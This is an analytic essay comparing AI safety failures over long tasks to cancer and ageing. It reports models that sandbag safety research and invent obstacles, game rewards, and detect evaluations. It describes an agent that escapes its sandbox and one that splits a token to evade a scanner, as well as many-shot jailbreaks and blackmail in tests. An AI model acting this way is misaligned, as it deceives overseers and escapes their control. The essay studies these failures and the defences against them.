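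Some of the improvement may also come from models recognising that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get the same low rates as one that behaves well everywhere.

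Reward hacking rates differ more between developers than between Anthropic's latest models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Frequent reward hacking is therefore avoidable with current training methods, but some widely used models still have high rates.

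A new model can also lapse where earlier ones did not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts an example in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. The model met about 10 per cent of the hidden criteria on the safety versions and 16 per cent on the capabilities versions. It sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist, and its written reasoning rarely contained an obvious decision to do less.

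Nobody built GPT-6 Astra to fail in this way, and there is no evidence that it was pursuing a plan. Marcus Williams, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the model may have treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Safety research often involves deception, attacks and other subjects that safety training teaches models to avoid, so the training may have caused the problem. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this problem.

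## Do very long tasks and conversations play the part of old age?

If unforeseen tasks correspond to new carcinogens, old age would correspond to a familiar kind of task that runs longer than the episodes in safety training. For this comparison to hold, models must now run past the lengths that their safety training covered, as people now live past the ages at which selection protected them well. The extra length must also make safe behaviour less reliable, not just give the model more time to fail.

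### How quickly have tasks grown longer?

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve to the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so METR calls h the agent's 50 per cent time horizon.

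METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more. The horizon therefore grew at least 16-fold in about 15 months. By comparison, life expectancy in rich countries is two to three times that of hunter-gatherers.

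METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that earlier agents often had the skills for each step of a long task but failed to string the steps together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes newer agents' ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

The highest figures are rough, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a human would need for them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of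 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling rate changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

Lengthening tasks by the same factor also doesn't always make them harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

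In November 2026, METR published a larger study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the study includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

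A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that needs a quarter of the human time would finish a 16-hour task in four hours, while another might run for days on a problem it never solves. We therefore can't use time horizons to determine whether models now run for longer than their safety training covered. For that we would need to compare the number of steps, or amount of text, in real use and in training.

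The best evidence of a gap comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for very long periods, and employees who used it saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI says that evaluations designed for shorter runs may overlook such problems. It does not say how long the episodes in the model's safety training were, so this is stronger evidence of a gap in testing than of a gap in training.

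### More time in which to fail

Suppose that an agent has the same small chance λ of a safety failure in every hour of running, however long it has already run. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then

P(t) = 1 − (1 − λ)^t.

If the hourly failure rate λ is 0.1 per cent, the probability P of at least one failure is 1.6 per cent over 16 hours and 63 per cent over 1,000, even though the agent is as safe in its last hour as in its first. A thousand separate one-hour runs would also produce at least one failure 63 per cent of the time, although no run would last long enough for the agent's safety properties to weaken.

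The table compares this agent with one whose hazard also starts at 0.1 per cent an hour but rises by 0.002 percentage points every hour.

| Hours of running | Constant hazard: chance of failure so far | Constant hazard: hazard per hour | Rising hazard: chance of failure so far | Rising hazard: hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.13% |
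| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | Almost 100% | 2.1% |

Both agents fail more often in longer runs, so a higher failure rate in long runs does not show that safe behaviour has weakened. The two agents are also hard to tell apart in short tests. To distinguish them reliably from their failure rates, a developer would need about 40,000 runs of each agent if each run lasted 16 hours, but about 250 if each lasted 100 hours.

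In the multistage model of cancer, the hazard rises with age even if every defence stays constant, because a cell needs several changes to become cancerous. Some agent failures may work the same way. For example, an agent might be able to do serious harm only after two separate lapses, such as losing track of an instruction and then obtaining a password. If each lapse is equally likely at any hour, the hazard of serious harm rises roughly in proportion to time. A rising hazard would therefore be consistent with a weakening defence but would not prove it.

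A constant hazard is a fair first approximation for ordinary mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2025 that METR's results up to then fitted a simple model in which an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. In that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

On OpenAI's own research tasks, success fell less with length than a constant hazard predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimated success rates in October 2026 of 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which would give only 21 per cent for the longer tasks. In March the rates were 23 and 13 per cent, where a constant hazard would give 5 per cent for the longer tasks. The chance of failure per hour of human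 work therefore seems to have been lower in the longer tasks.

The agents did not necessarily become more reliable as they went on, because the tasks in the two groups are different and an agent can't do some tasks at all. On METR tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Impossible tasks lower the success rate at every length, which can make the decline look shallower than it is within any one kind of task. A weakening defence could go unnoticed in pooled data for the same reason.

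These figures measure failure to finish a task. An agent can fail at a task safely, or complete it by doing something forbidden, so the safety hazard need not follow the same curve.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, after people in acute crises had used ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period.

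This is the closest match to old age that any developer has reported in a widely used model. The same safeguard works early in a conversation and fails later, with the same person and on the same subject. But OpenAI gave no failure rates for conversations of different lengths. Even if the chance of failure were the same for every message, many conversations would begin safely and end badly. OpenAI's statement that safety training may degrade could be based on internal measurements or inferred from such cases.

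People also say different things in long conversations than in short ones. Someone may reveal a plan gradually, through messages that each seem harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to recognise risk that emerges this way. If the model misses such clues, it fails because they are spread across several messages, which could happen in a conversation of ten messages as well as in one of a thousand.

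In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues split the instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across 15 models. Putting all the pieces into a single message recovered most of the loss. Performance declined even when the instructions were split over just two messages, so the cause was the unfamiliar way of receiving a task more than the length of the conversation.

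Long conversations can also contain more material that pushes a model towards bad behaviour. In 2024 Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic wrote prompts filled with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, followed by a real harmful request. Five exchanges had little effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. Standard safety training raised the number of exchanges an attacker needed, but adding more exchanges still strengthened the attack at about the same rate.

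That result resembles the effect of a growing dose of a carcinogen more than ageing. Length was necessary only because it made room for the harmful examples. The experiment also suggests how an ordinary conversation could get worse, since a slightly improper answer from the model becomes a bad example in the same conversation.

Developers can reduce such failures. In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five exchanges because very long sessions could confuse the model. OpenAI later claimed, according to The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations about mental health. This figure does not show whether reliability still fell as those conversations went on, but it suggests that any weakness in 2025 was not a fixed property of language models.

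### Why long-running agents broke their limits

OpenAI describes two failures of its long-running model in detail. In one, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen and used the method.

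Earlier models gave up when the sandbox stopped them. The number of attempts alone could explain the difference. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way out, a model that tries twice will get out 2 per cent of the time, and one that tries 200 times will get out 87 per cent of the time. But a safe model would have stopped at the barrier or asked for permission, so the later model's persistence was part of the failure. It may also have treated the contest's instructions as permission. That would be a fault in resolving conflicting instructions, which could occur at any point in a run.

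In the second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them again when the program ran. It wrote in both its comments and its reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

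Neither case looks like a defence that has worn out. A model that had forgotten its limits would have had no reason to disguise the token. Training had produced a model that keeps working towards a goal when it meets an obstacle, which helps it do difficult research and also get round security checks. The trait resembles antagonistic pleiotropy, except that the harm need not come late in the run, because a persistent model can cause it as soon as it meets a barrier.

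Forgetting is a better candidate for the counterpart of ageing. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. After it trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. This fits the idea that the original training included too few long episodes in which an early instruction still mattered late on. It also fits a simpler explanation, that keeping track of a lot of text is difficult and any extra practice helps. OpenAI does not report how often models forgot instructions at different run lengths.

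OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions, then repeated some of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model's commands had stopped responding, so it ordered every program it had permission to stop to shut down, but the order never took effect. An agent is more likely to meet this kind of failure in a week than in an hour, but it may respond the same way in both cases.

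The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* mentions several other incidents in 2026 in which AI agents hacked into computer systems. In the cases that Anthropic disclosed, the models were taking tests of their hacking skills, and mistakes in the set-up let them reach real systems. The test setting probably explains much of the behaviour, because a hacking test rewards attacks, and a model that treats everything it can reach as part of the test will attack real systems too. Persistence would have given it more chances to find a route out. These explanations don't require the model to have become less safe during the run.

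### Testing for a weakness that grows with length

In 2025, Arike and colleagues measured safe behaviour over long runs more directly. They gave agents a goal, for example in simulated stock trading, then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest test. All the models drifted to some degree, and drift was linked to a tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text, which grew as the text lengthened. Because the pressure also built up as the text lengthened, the result does not isolate the effect of length.

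Another experiment that year did separate length from accumulated damage, though only for arithmetic. Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. The task never became harder, but accuracy at each step fell as the turns went by. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and accuracy late in the task was lower when it contained more. The largest models did well with a long error-free record but worse with one that had many errors. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect.

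The decline in those largest models came mostly from their own accumulated errors and hardly at all from the length of the run. This resembles the distinction between mutations that build up over a life and a defence that weakens with age. Researchers could use the same method to study safety by editing the record of a long run to add or remove small rule violations, then measuring how often the model commits a larger one.

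Failure rates from ordinary use cannot show whether a long run itself makes an agent more likely to fail, even if developers record the hour of each failure. Smooth runs end early, so the late hours come disproportionately from runs in which the agent has met obstacles. The failure rate could rise over time simply because agents that meet obstacles are more likely to break rules. Peto and colleagues faced a similar problem with cancer and dealt with it by exposing mice of different ages to the same carcinogen.

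Researchers could do the same with agents by placing the same temptation, such as a password the agent isn't allowed to use, at a random point in each run. If agents gave in 2 per cent of the time in the first hour and 4 per cent in the fiftieth, about 1,100 runs at each point would usually be enough to detect the difference. Running every late trial from the beginning would take about 55,000 hours, but researchers could save fewer long runs and restart many copies from each, if they accounted for similarities between copies of the same run.

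A further group of runs would test whether the long history caused the failures. At the fiftieth hour, a fresh copy of the model would receive the same files and a short, accurate summary of the instructions and the work so far, but not the full record. If the fresh copy resisted the temptation as well as agents do in the first hour, the long record would be the likely cause, and developers could limit the problem by restarting agents regularly. If it gave in as often as the agent it had replaced, the cause would probably be the task or the state of the files, and restarting would not help.

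## What makes a defence hold outside the conditions that shaped it?

A breeder can weaken the selection shadow by choosing the age at which animals reproduce, and a developer can add neglected situations to a model's training. A defence may also be general enough to work in situations nobody included. When a defence fails, people can intervene from outside, as doctors do when they treat cancer.

### Fruit flies bred from old parents

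Hamilton's F(a) depends on when animals reproduce. *Genetic, Environmental, and Stochastic Components of Lifespan Variability* describes early experiments that bred fruit flies from parents either 3 to 10 days old or four to eight weeks old. With the young parents, F(a) is zero from day 10, because a fly that dies after that has already laid all the eggs that count. With the old parents, F(a) stays at 1 until four weeks, because a fly that dies sooner contributes no offspring to the next generation. If eggs from each day between four and eight weeks count equally, selection is still at half strength at six weeks.

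The theory predicts that flies bred from old parents will evolve to age later. Earlier tests had given inconsistent results, so Rose repeated the experiment with replicate populations, and senescence came later each time (*Laboratory Evolution of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila Melanogaster*, 1984). Leo Luckinbill and colleagues published a matching experiment in the same year, and researchers kept its flies breeding for more than 35 years. *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila* (Fabian, Garschall and colleagues, 2018) reports that after at least 144 generations, the selected flies lived 40 to 50 per cent longer than controls bred at random ages.

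Selection can change lifespan quickly. Arking (1987), in *Successful selection for increased longevity in Drosophila*, reported that after 25 generations of selection, the average lifespan in one line was longer than the maximum among the controls. He attributed the whole increase to a later onset of senescence. *Evolution of accelerated senescence in laboratory populations of Drosophila* (Mueller, 1987) reports the opposite change in flies kept for more than 120 generations. Senescence accelerated in populations that could breed only in the first few days of adult life.

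When Fabian and colleagues infected the long-lived flies with fungi, bacteria and viruses, the flies also survived all three better than the controls did, although nobody had directly selected them for resistance to infection. As they aged, they tended to make fewer antimicrobial molecules when infected, so their immune response was not simply stronger. In a separate experiment, an overactive immune system greatly shortened flies' lives. Breeding from old parents seems to have favoured better regulation of a defence that works against many kinds of infection.

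These experiments show that later reproduction can improve the body's upkeep in later life, and cancer defences are only one part of that upkeep. They did not measure cancer, which is rare in adult flies because few of their cells divide.

Laboratories usually breed flies young, which lets mutations that cause harm late in life build up. Linnen, Tatar and Promislow (2001), in *Cultural artifacts*, suggest that the flies selected for long life may live longer merely because they regain vigour that laboratory flies had lost. If so, the experiments exaggerate how far selection could extend the life of a wild fly. This explanation still depends on the selection shadow, because early breeding would have created the weakness and late breeding would have removed it.

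Longer life usually comes with a disadvantage. Luckinbill's selected flies lay fewer eggs when young, as antagonistic pleiotropy predicts. In *A test of evolutionary theories of senescence*, Rose and Charlesworth (1980) found evidence for antagonistic pleiotropy in flies but none for mutation accumulation. The review *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* reaches a similar conclusion from later selection experiments. Both mechanisms could still contribute, especially if Linnen and colleagues are right about laboratory flies.

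### Island opossums and guppies

Wild populations give less consistent results. Opossums on Sapelo Island, off the coast of Georgia, have lived for about 4,000 years with few of the predators that kill most mainland opossums. Steven Austad reported in 1993 that the island females lived about 25 per cent longer on average and had a maximum lifespan about 45 per cent longer. They also had smaller litters, and the collagen in their tail tendons aged more slowly. But Austad compared one island with one mainland site, so differences in food or disease could explain part of the result.

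A better controlled comparison, in guppies, gave the opposite result. *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* compared the descendants of fish from places with many predators and places with few, in two separate river systems, after raising them in a laboratory without predators. Descendants of fish from the dangerous places matured earlier and had more young, but they also had lower death rates throughout life and a longer median lifespan, although they were expected to age sooner. One possible reason is that predators catch weak fish more often than strong ones, which would strengthen selection for a sound body.

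A safer environment therefore does not reliably produce better defences in old age. The fly breeders got a consistent result because they made reproduction depend on surviving to old age. Similarly, adding long tasks to a model's training should improve safety late in a task only if the reward depends on safe behaviour at that stage.

### Safety training in more languages and formats

Researchers can test whether safety training works under new conditions by translating harmful requests into languages that the training did not cover. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, did this with two small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In their English reasoning, the models sometimes identified a request as harmful, but they still answered it in the user's language.

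To test whether poorer reasoning caused the unsafe answers, the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with what it had written for the English version of the same request. The models now had the warning in that reasoning but still gave unsafe answers almost as often. Across six languages, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer went from 16.1 to 16.0 per cent in Qwen3 8B and from 8.4 to 8.0 per cent in Gemma 4 12B.

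Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in those six languages, rewarding answers that agreed with the reasoning about whether to help. They adjusted only the parameters that seemed to carry information from the reasoning to the answer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded in four other languages.

| Untrained language | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after | Gemma 4 12B, before | Gemma 4 12B, after |
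|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62.9% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Javanese | 12.7% | 0.6% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Bulgarian | 11.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Vietnamese | 6.7% | 2.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | 23.5% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 5.6% |

Swahili accounts for more than two thirds of Qwen's improvement. Without it, the average would still have fallen from 10.4 to 1.3 per cent. Gemma's failure rate fell by only about 40 per cent.

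The choice of parameters mattered mainly for harmless requests. When the researchers adjusted the same number of randomly chosen parameters in Qwen, harmful requests in the main tests failed almost as often as with the selected parameters. But the model also refused 52 per cent of harmless requests, up from 4.4 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent when the selected parameters were adjusted.

This method depends on the model recognising harm. The reward is for agreement between the reasoning and the answer, so a harmful answer earns full reward if the reasoning treated the request as acceptable. The tests in new languages also covered only one kind of novelty, since the harmful requests were of familiar types.

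*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower kind of transfer in robot planning. The study trained models to plan tasks such as stacking blocks or ferrying cars while following safety rules, such as a limit on the ferry's load. After imitation training, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 broke a safety rule in 4 per cent of its plans for new problems. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.5 per cent, using an automatic checker that gave unsafe plans a lower reward than safe plans that did not reach the goal.

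All four kinds of task that Fan and colleagues tested were in the model's training, although they describe the result as generalisation across domains. Only the format of the problems was new. The model had seen problems only in a formal planning language, and it was tested on the same problems in ordinary English and in JSON, a common data format. With 200 problems in each format, it produced 1 unsafe plan in the planning language, 8 (4 per cent) in English and 5 (2.5 per cent) in JSON. These counts are small, so the exact differences are uncertain. Most of the safe behaviour carried over to the new formats, but the experiment cannot show how the model would plan an unfamiliar kind of task.

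### Can trap questions teach caution?

Training might transfer further if it taught a general habit that also helps with safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Routine Compliance* with trap questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance makes walking seem sensible. Harmful requests often work in a similar way, with innocent details that distract from the real aim.

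The researchers collected 72,000 trap questions, mostly about everyday matters, from a Chinese internet forum. A copy of each model acted as its teacher and received a note explaining the trap. The student saw only the question and learned to match the teacher's predictions as it wrote its own answer. Some models then received ordinary safety training on 5,000 examples, none containing a disguised attack.

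The next table shows the share of answers that another model classified as unsafe or controversial. Each figure is an average over three small models and three sets of harmful requests, most of them disguised.

| Extra training | Unsafe or controversial answers |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Trap questions only | 52.8% |
| Safety examples only | 53.3% |
| Trap questions, then safety examples | 41.4% |

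Trap questions helped about as much as safety examples. Using both reduced the rate by 20.7 percentage points, slightly more than the sum of the separate reductions, so the models seem to have learned something from the trap questions that they did not learn from the safety examples. But models with both kinds of training refused harmless requests slightly more often than models with safety training alone, by 0.8 to 2 percentage points.

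A stronger method of safety training left less for trap questions to improve. It brought the average rate down to 17.4 per cent alone and to 15.1 per cent after training on trap questions. Wang and colleagues ran each training setup only once per model, so this smaller difference could be due to chance. Just under 1 per cent of the trap questions concerned safety, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment without them. In Murray and colleagues' work on Tülu 3, a few hundred examples created a lasting habit, which gives some reason to think that these few safety questions could matter.

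The models' written reasoning suggests how the safety training worked. Models trained with and without trap questions were about equally good at identifying what a disguised request asked for. But those trained with them more often had a safety rule govern the response before any harmful planning began, by about 15 percentage points. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model can notice danger without acting on it.

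Wang and colleagues also analysed when such training should transfer. They assume that a disguise changes the surface of a request but not its meaning, and ask how far it shifts the model's internal representation of the request. In a simplified linear model, the average shift is at most

ρ · [(cos α / κ) · √(E/μ) + L · sin α].

Here ρ is how much the disguise changes the surface, and E is the error that remains after training on trap questions. The quantities κ and μ measure how varied those questions were in form and content. L is the model's sensitivity to kinds of surface change that training did not cover, and α is the angle between the disguise and the kinds that training did cover.

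If training covered the disguise completely, α is zero and only the first term remains. Better or more varied training then makes the possible shift smaller. If the disguise is entirely different in kind, α is 90 degrees and the limit becomes ρ · L, however well the model learned the trap questions. Even at 30 degrees, half of the L term remains. Wang and colleagues did not measure these quantities in their models, so the formula explains why transfer could happen but cannot predict how much.

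More varied training protects best against the kinds of novelty that developers thought to include. Breeding from parents aged four to eight weeks has a similar limit, because it does not select directly for survival at 12 weeks.

### Teaching principles and reasons

A safety property as general as p53, which responds to DNA damage whatever its cause, would come from a principle that the model could apply to situations its training examples never included. OpenAI introduced a method of this kind, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024:

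1. Developers give a model a request together with a written specification of how it should behave. The model reasons about which parts of the specification apply and then answers.
2. Another model grades the results against the specification, and the developers keep the best ones.
3. They train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without seeing the specification, so it must learn the content.
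4. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which a grader with access to the specification scores the answers.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used this method to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, hiding a mistake or deliberately doing badly on a test. The specification required the models not to deceive people or act covertly, and to report conflicts openly.

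The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations that were unlike the training tasks and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in the model o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, about a 30-fold reduction in both. The improvement was much smaller in tests based on ordinary use of ChatGPT, where o3's rate of misbehaviour fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. Those tests covered different kinds of misbehaviour, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the 30-fold reduction does not apply everywhere.

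The models may also have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. They often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to make a model more convinced of this, and more common when they made it less convinced.

Test recognition would have to be extremely reliable to explain the whole improvement. Suppose training only helped o3 recognise tests, and that o3 never acted covertly when it recognised one but still did so 13 per cent of the time otherwise. It would have to recognise about 97 per cent of the tests to reach a rate of 0.4 per cent. It is much more plausible that recognition explains a smaller part of the improvement. If o3 recognised half of the tests, its failure rate in real use would be 0.8 per cent, twice the measured rate but still far below 13 per cent.

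In a further experiment, the researchers applied the anti-deception training to a model they had already trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but more determined testing still found misbehaviour. The method can therefore suppress an existing bad tendency without necessarily removing it.

None of these results shows that the reasons in a specification matter more than the examples of good behaviour that accompany them, but Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) compares the two more directly. Anthropic tested whether models would do something seriously wrong to reach a goal or avoid being shut down, as Claude models had done in earlier experiments when they blackmailed a fictional engineer. Training on examples in which the model behaved well in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When Anthropic rewrote the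 examples so that the model also considered its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

Anthropic got a similar improvement by training a model on conversations in which it gave careful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma, even though in the tests the model faced the dilemma itself. This training took far less data than training on situations like the tests, and it worked better on a wider set of safety evaluations. This is good evidence that learning to explain a choice can help a model in unfamiliar situations. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and the rewritten examples may have been better in other ways.

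A principle only helps if the model recognises that it applies. OpenAI's long-running model may have treated a contest's instructions as a valid exception when it posted its results on GitHub. The protein p53 has a similar limit in asbestos exposure. It can respond once DNA is damaged, but it cannot stop macrophages from attacking a fibre they can't destroy.

Relying on one general defence also makes losing it more serious, as when a cell loses *TP53*. If a model's safe behaviour in many situations depends on one general tendency, later training that weakens that tendency could make the model less safe in all of them at once. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model misbehaved more widely after reward hacking, which is a warning of this risk.

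### Vaccines, screening and giving up smoking

Natural selection can respond to a danger only after the danger has reduced reproduction, but people can act on a cause of cancer as soon as they identify it. The human papillomavirus (HPV), for example, causes nearly all cervical cancer. In 2021 Milena Falcaro and colleagues compared women in England who had been offered an HPV vaccine with slightly older women who had not. Cervical cancer was 87 per cent less common in those offered the vaccine at age 12 or 13, but only 34 per cent less common in those offered it between 16 and 18. Many of the older girls had probably been exposed to the virus already.

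Stopping an exposure helps even though a person's inherited defences stay the same. In 2000 Richard Peto and colleagues estimated that British men who kept smoking had about a 16 per cent risk of lung cancer by age 75. The risk was 10 per cent for men who stopped at 60, 6 per cent for those who stopped at 50, 3 per cent for those who stopped at 40 and 2 per cent for those who stopped at 30.

Screening can find cancers whose causes nobody has removed, but it misses many. In a US trial of about 53,000 heavy smokers and former smokers, published in 2011, yearly CT scans reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20 per cent compared with chest X-rays. A yearly scan will probably catch a slow-growing tumour, which may be visible for years before it causes symptoms, but a fast-growing one can appear and spread between scans.

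Outside correction also cannot begin until someone discovers the danger, and by then much of the harm may be unavoidable. Britain banned the last permitted type of asbestos in 1999, yet mesothelioma was still killing more than 2,000 people a year there two decades later.

### Monitoring, staged release and retraining

Developers can correct a model much faster than public health measures can reduce cancer. Anthropic, for example, greatly reduced its models' use of forbidden resources in sandbox tests within about five months. Like a vaccine, this kind of retraining needs a known target. A developer could therefore keep correcting known failures and remain unprepared for new ones, as with the yearly questions in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment.

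Monitoring is closer to cancer screening. A monitor that reviews a whole run, like OpenAI's, can detect a plan that no single action reveals, but it needs enough time to stop the plan. It has many chances to stop a model that spends an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, but may have none to stop one that deletes a database with a single command. A monitor that is a trained model may also fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the model it watches.

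Staged release, in which developers first give a model to a small group, limits the harm from failures that occur early and often. It provides less information about rare failures. If a model is used 100,000 times without a serious failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A rate just below that would still produce almost 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. The estimate also holds only if later users give the model the same kinds of task as the first group, which they often do not.

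AI models might speed up correction by doing some of the safety research themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with automated alignment researchers, AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results. Their problem was how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

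(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score).

A value of 0 means the strong student does no better than its weak teacher, and a value of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of work on existing methods. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, or about 800 hours of combined work.

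The agents' methods transferred unevenly. On new datasets, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, and the second-best made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had apparently found methods suited to the models and data they were working with.

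The agents also tried to cheat. In a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which bypassed the weak teacher. In a coding task, another ran the programs against tests and read off the correct answers. Anthropic detected these cases and excluded them. Automated research can produce possible corrections much faster than people, but someone still has to check that each one works outside the experiment that produced it.

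## How good is the comparison between evolution and training?

AI researchers have argued for years about whether evolution is a useful guide to AI training. Nearly all of that argument concerns human desires. Some of the objections apply equally to a comparison based on cancer defences, but several of the most important do not.

### Contraception and the aims of an AI

The best-known version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Natural selection favoured genes that increased inclusive fitness, but it produced people who want sex, among other things, rather than inclusive fitness itself. For most of human history sex led to children, but contraception let people have sex without having them, and most people welcomed it.

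Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, they liken gradient descent to natural selection because both blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour meets some requirement. Many different drives could produce the same good behaviour in training. A model may acquire one that happened to go with high scores, and that drive may lead to very different behaviour once the model has abilities and options it lacked in training.

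This argument can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion, which few people dispute, is that rewarding a system for something need not make that thing its goal. One view in *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, is that evolution is a perfectly good example of this, though other examples would also work.

The history of one species is little evidence that training an advanced AI will, by default, give it catastrophically wrong drives. It also isn't clear that the human case counts as a failure. Most people still want children, and there are now more than eight billion of us. But birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and reliable contraception has been widely available for only a few generations.

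### Did evolution train people's values?

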